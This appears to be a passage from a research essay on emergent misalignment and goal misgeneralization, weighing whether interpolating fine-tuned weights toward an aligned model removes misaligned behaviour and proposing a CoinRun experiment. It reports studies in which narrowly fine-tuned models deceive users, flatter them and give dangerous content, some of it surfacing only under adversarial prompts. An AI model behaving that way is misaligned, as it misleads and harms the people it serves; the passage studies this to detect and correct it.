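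Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar link in models trained on risky financial advice. The better a model fitted the training data, the more misaligned it became. They tried different learning-rate schedules, but found no run that fitted the data equally well and behaved meaningfully better.

Unlike shrinkage, extra data changes what the training rewards, so it can remove a bias common to every run. The same remedy works in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

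### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Goals are harder to measure than accuracy on ImageNet, where each photograph comes with a correct label. They have to be inferred from behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and it moved right past coins that were not in its way. Its small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for coins.

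The usual score for emergent misalignment has a similar weakness. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in how often they showed each behaviour. A mixture with half the original rate might therefore still deceive users even if it no longer used abusive language.

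Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on misaligned advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries in three subjects. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same kind of request in a new subject than to a new kind of request in the same subject. So testing an averaged model only on summaries could miss misalignment that it still shows when giving advice.

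Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with harmful aims. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field's evidence, reports that training on harmless scatological preferences made 4.5% of coherent answers misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that Kaczér and colleagues measured after training on insecure code. Evidence of recovery can also be misleading. Askin and colleagues restored alignment with good examples of almost any kind, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similarly rapid recovery largely to differences in the length of the training responses.

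A model that scores well can also have a disposition that only other prompts bring out. Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to models whose training they had stopped early, before any misalignment was visible. One of them, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on interpolated models.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

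Few studies have tested interpolation directly. Farn and colleagues varied α across the whole path but measured only refusals after harmless training. Zhou and Rodolà used misaligned models but mostly mixed them with a third set of weights. No published study seems to have tested interpolation on goal misgeneralization.

CoinRun would suit such a test because its intended goal is known. Researchers could first train an agent on levels with the coin in varied positions until it reliably sought the coin, so that θ0 had the intended goal. They would then fine-tune several copies on harder levels with the coin always at the end, and test mixtures on hard levels with the coin elsewhere.

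The test should record separately whether the agent survives to a point where the routes to the coin and the exit divide, and which route it then takes. Counting coins would not be enough, because the count depends on both. The original agent might die before reaching the coin and the fine-tuned one might run past it, so a mixture could collect more coins than either just by combining some of the new skill with some of the old goal.

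If the average of several fine-tuned agents still heads for the exit, the error is bias. If mixtures with θ0 go for the coin again and can still survive the hard levels, shrinkage is a useful compromise. None of the accounts predicts a mixture that chooses the coin more reliably than θ0 on levels that both can survive.

The language-model version needs the same separation. It would interpolate between the weights of an aligned model and its narrowly fine-tuned version, with several seeds and a matched run on harmless data, and plot the narrow skill and each kind of misbehaviour against α. Testing with adversarial prompts at every α would help distinguish a mixture that has lost the unwanted behaviour from one that shows it less often.
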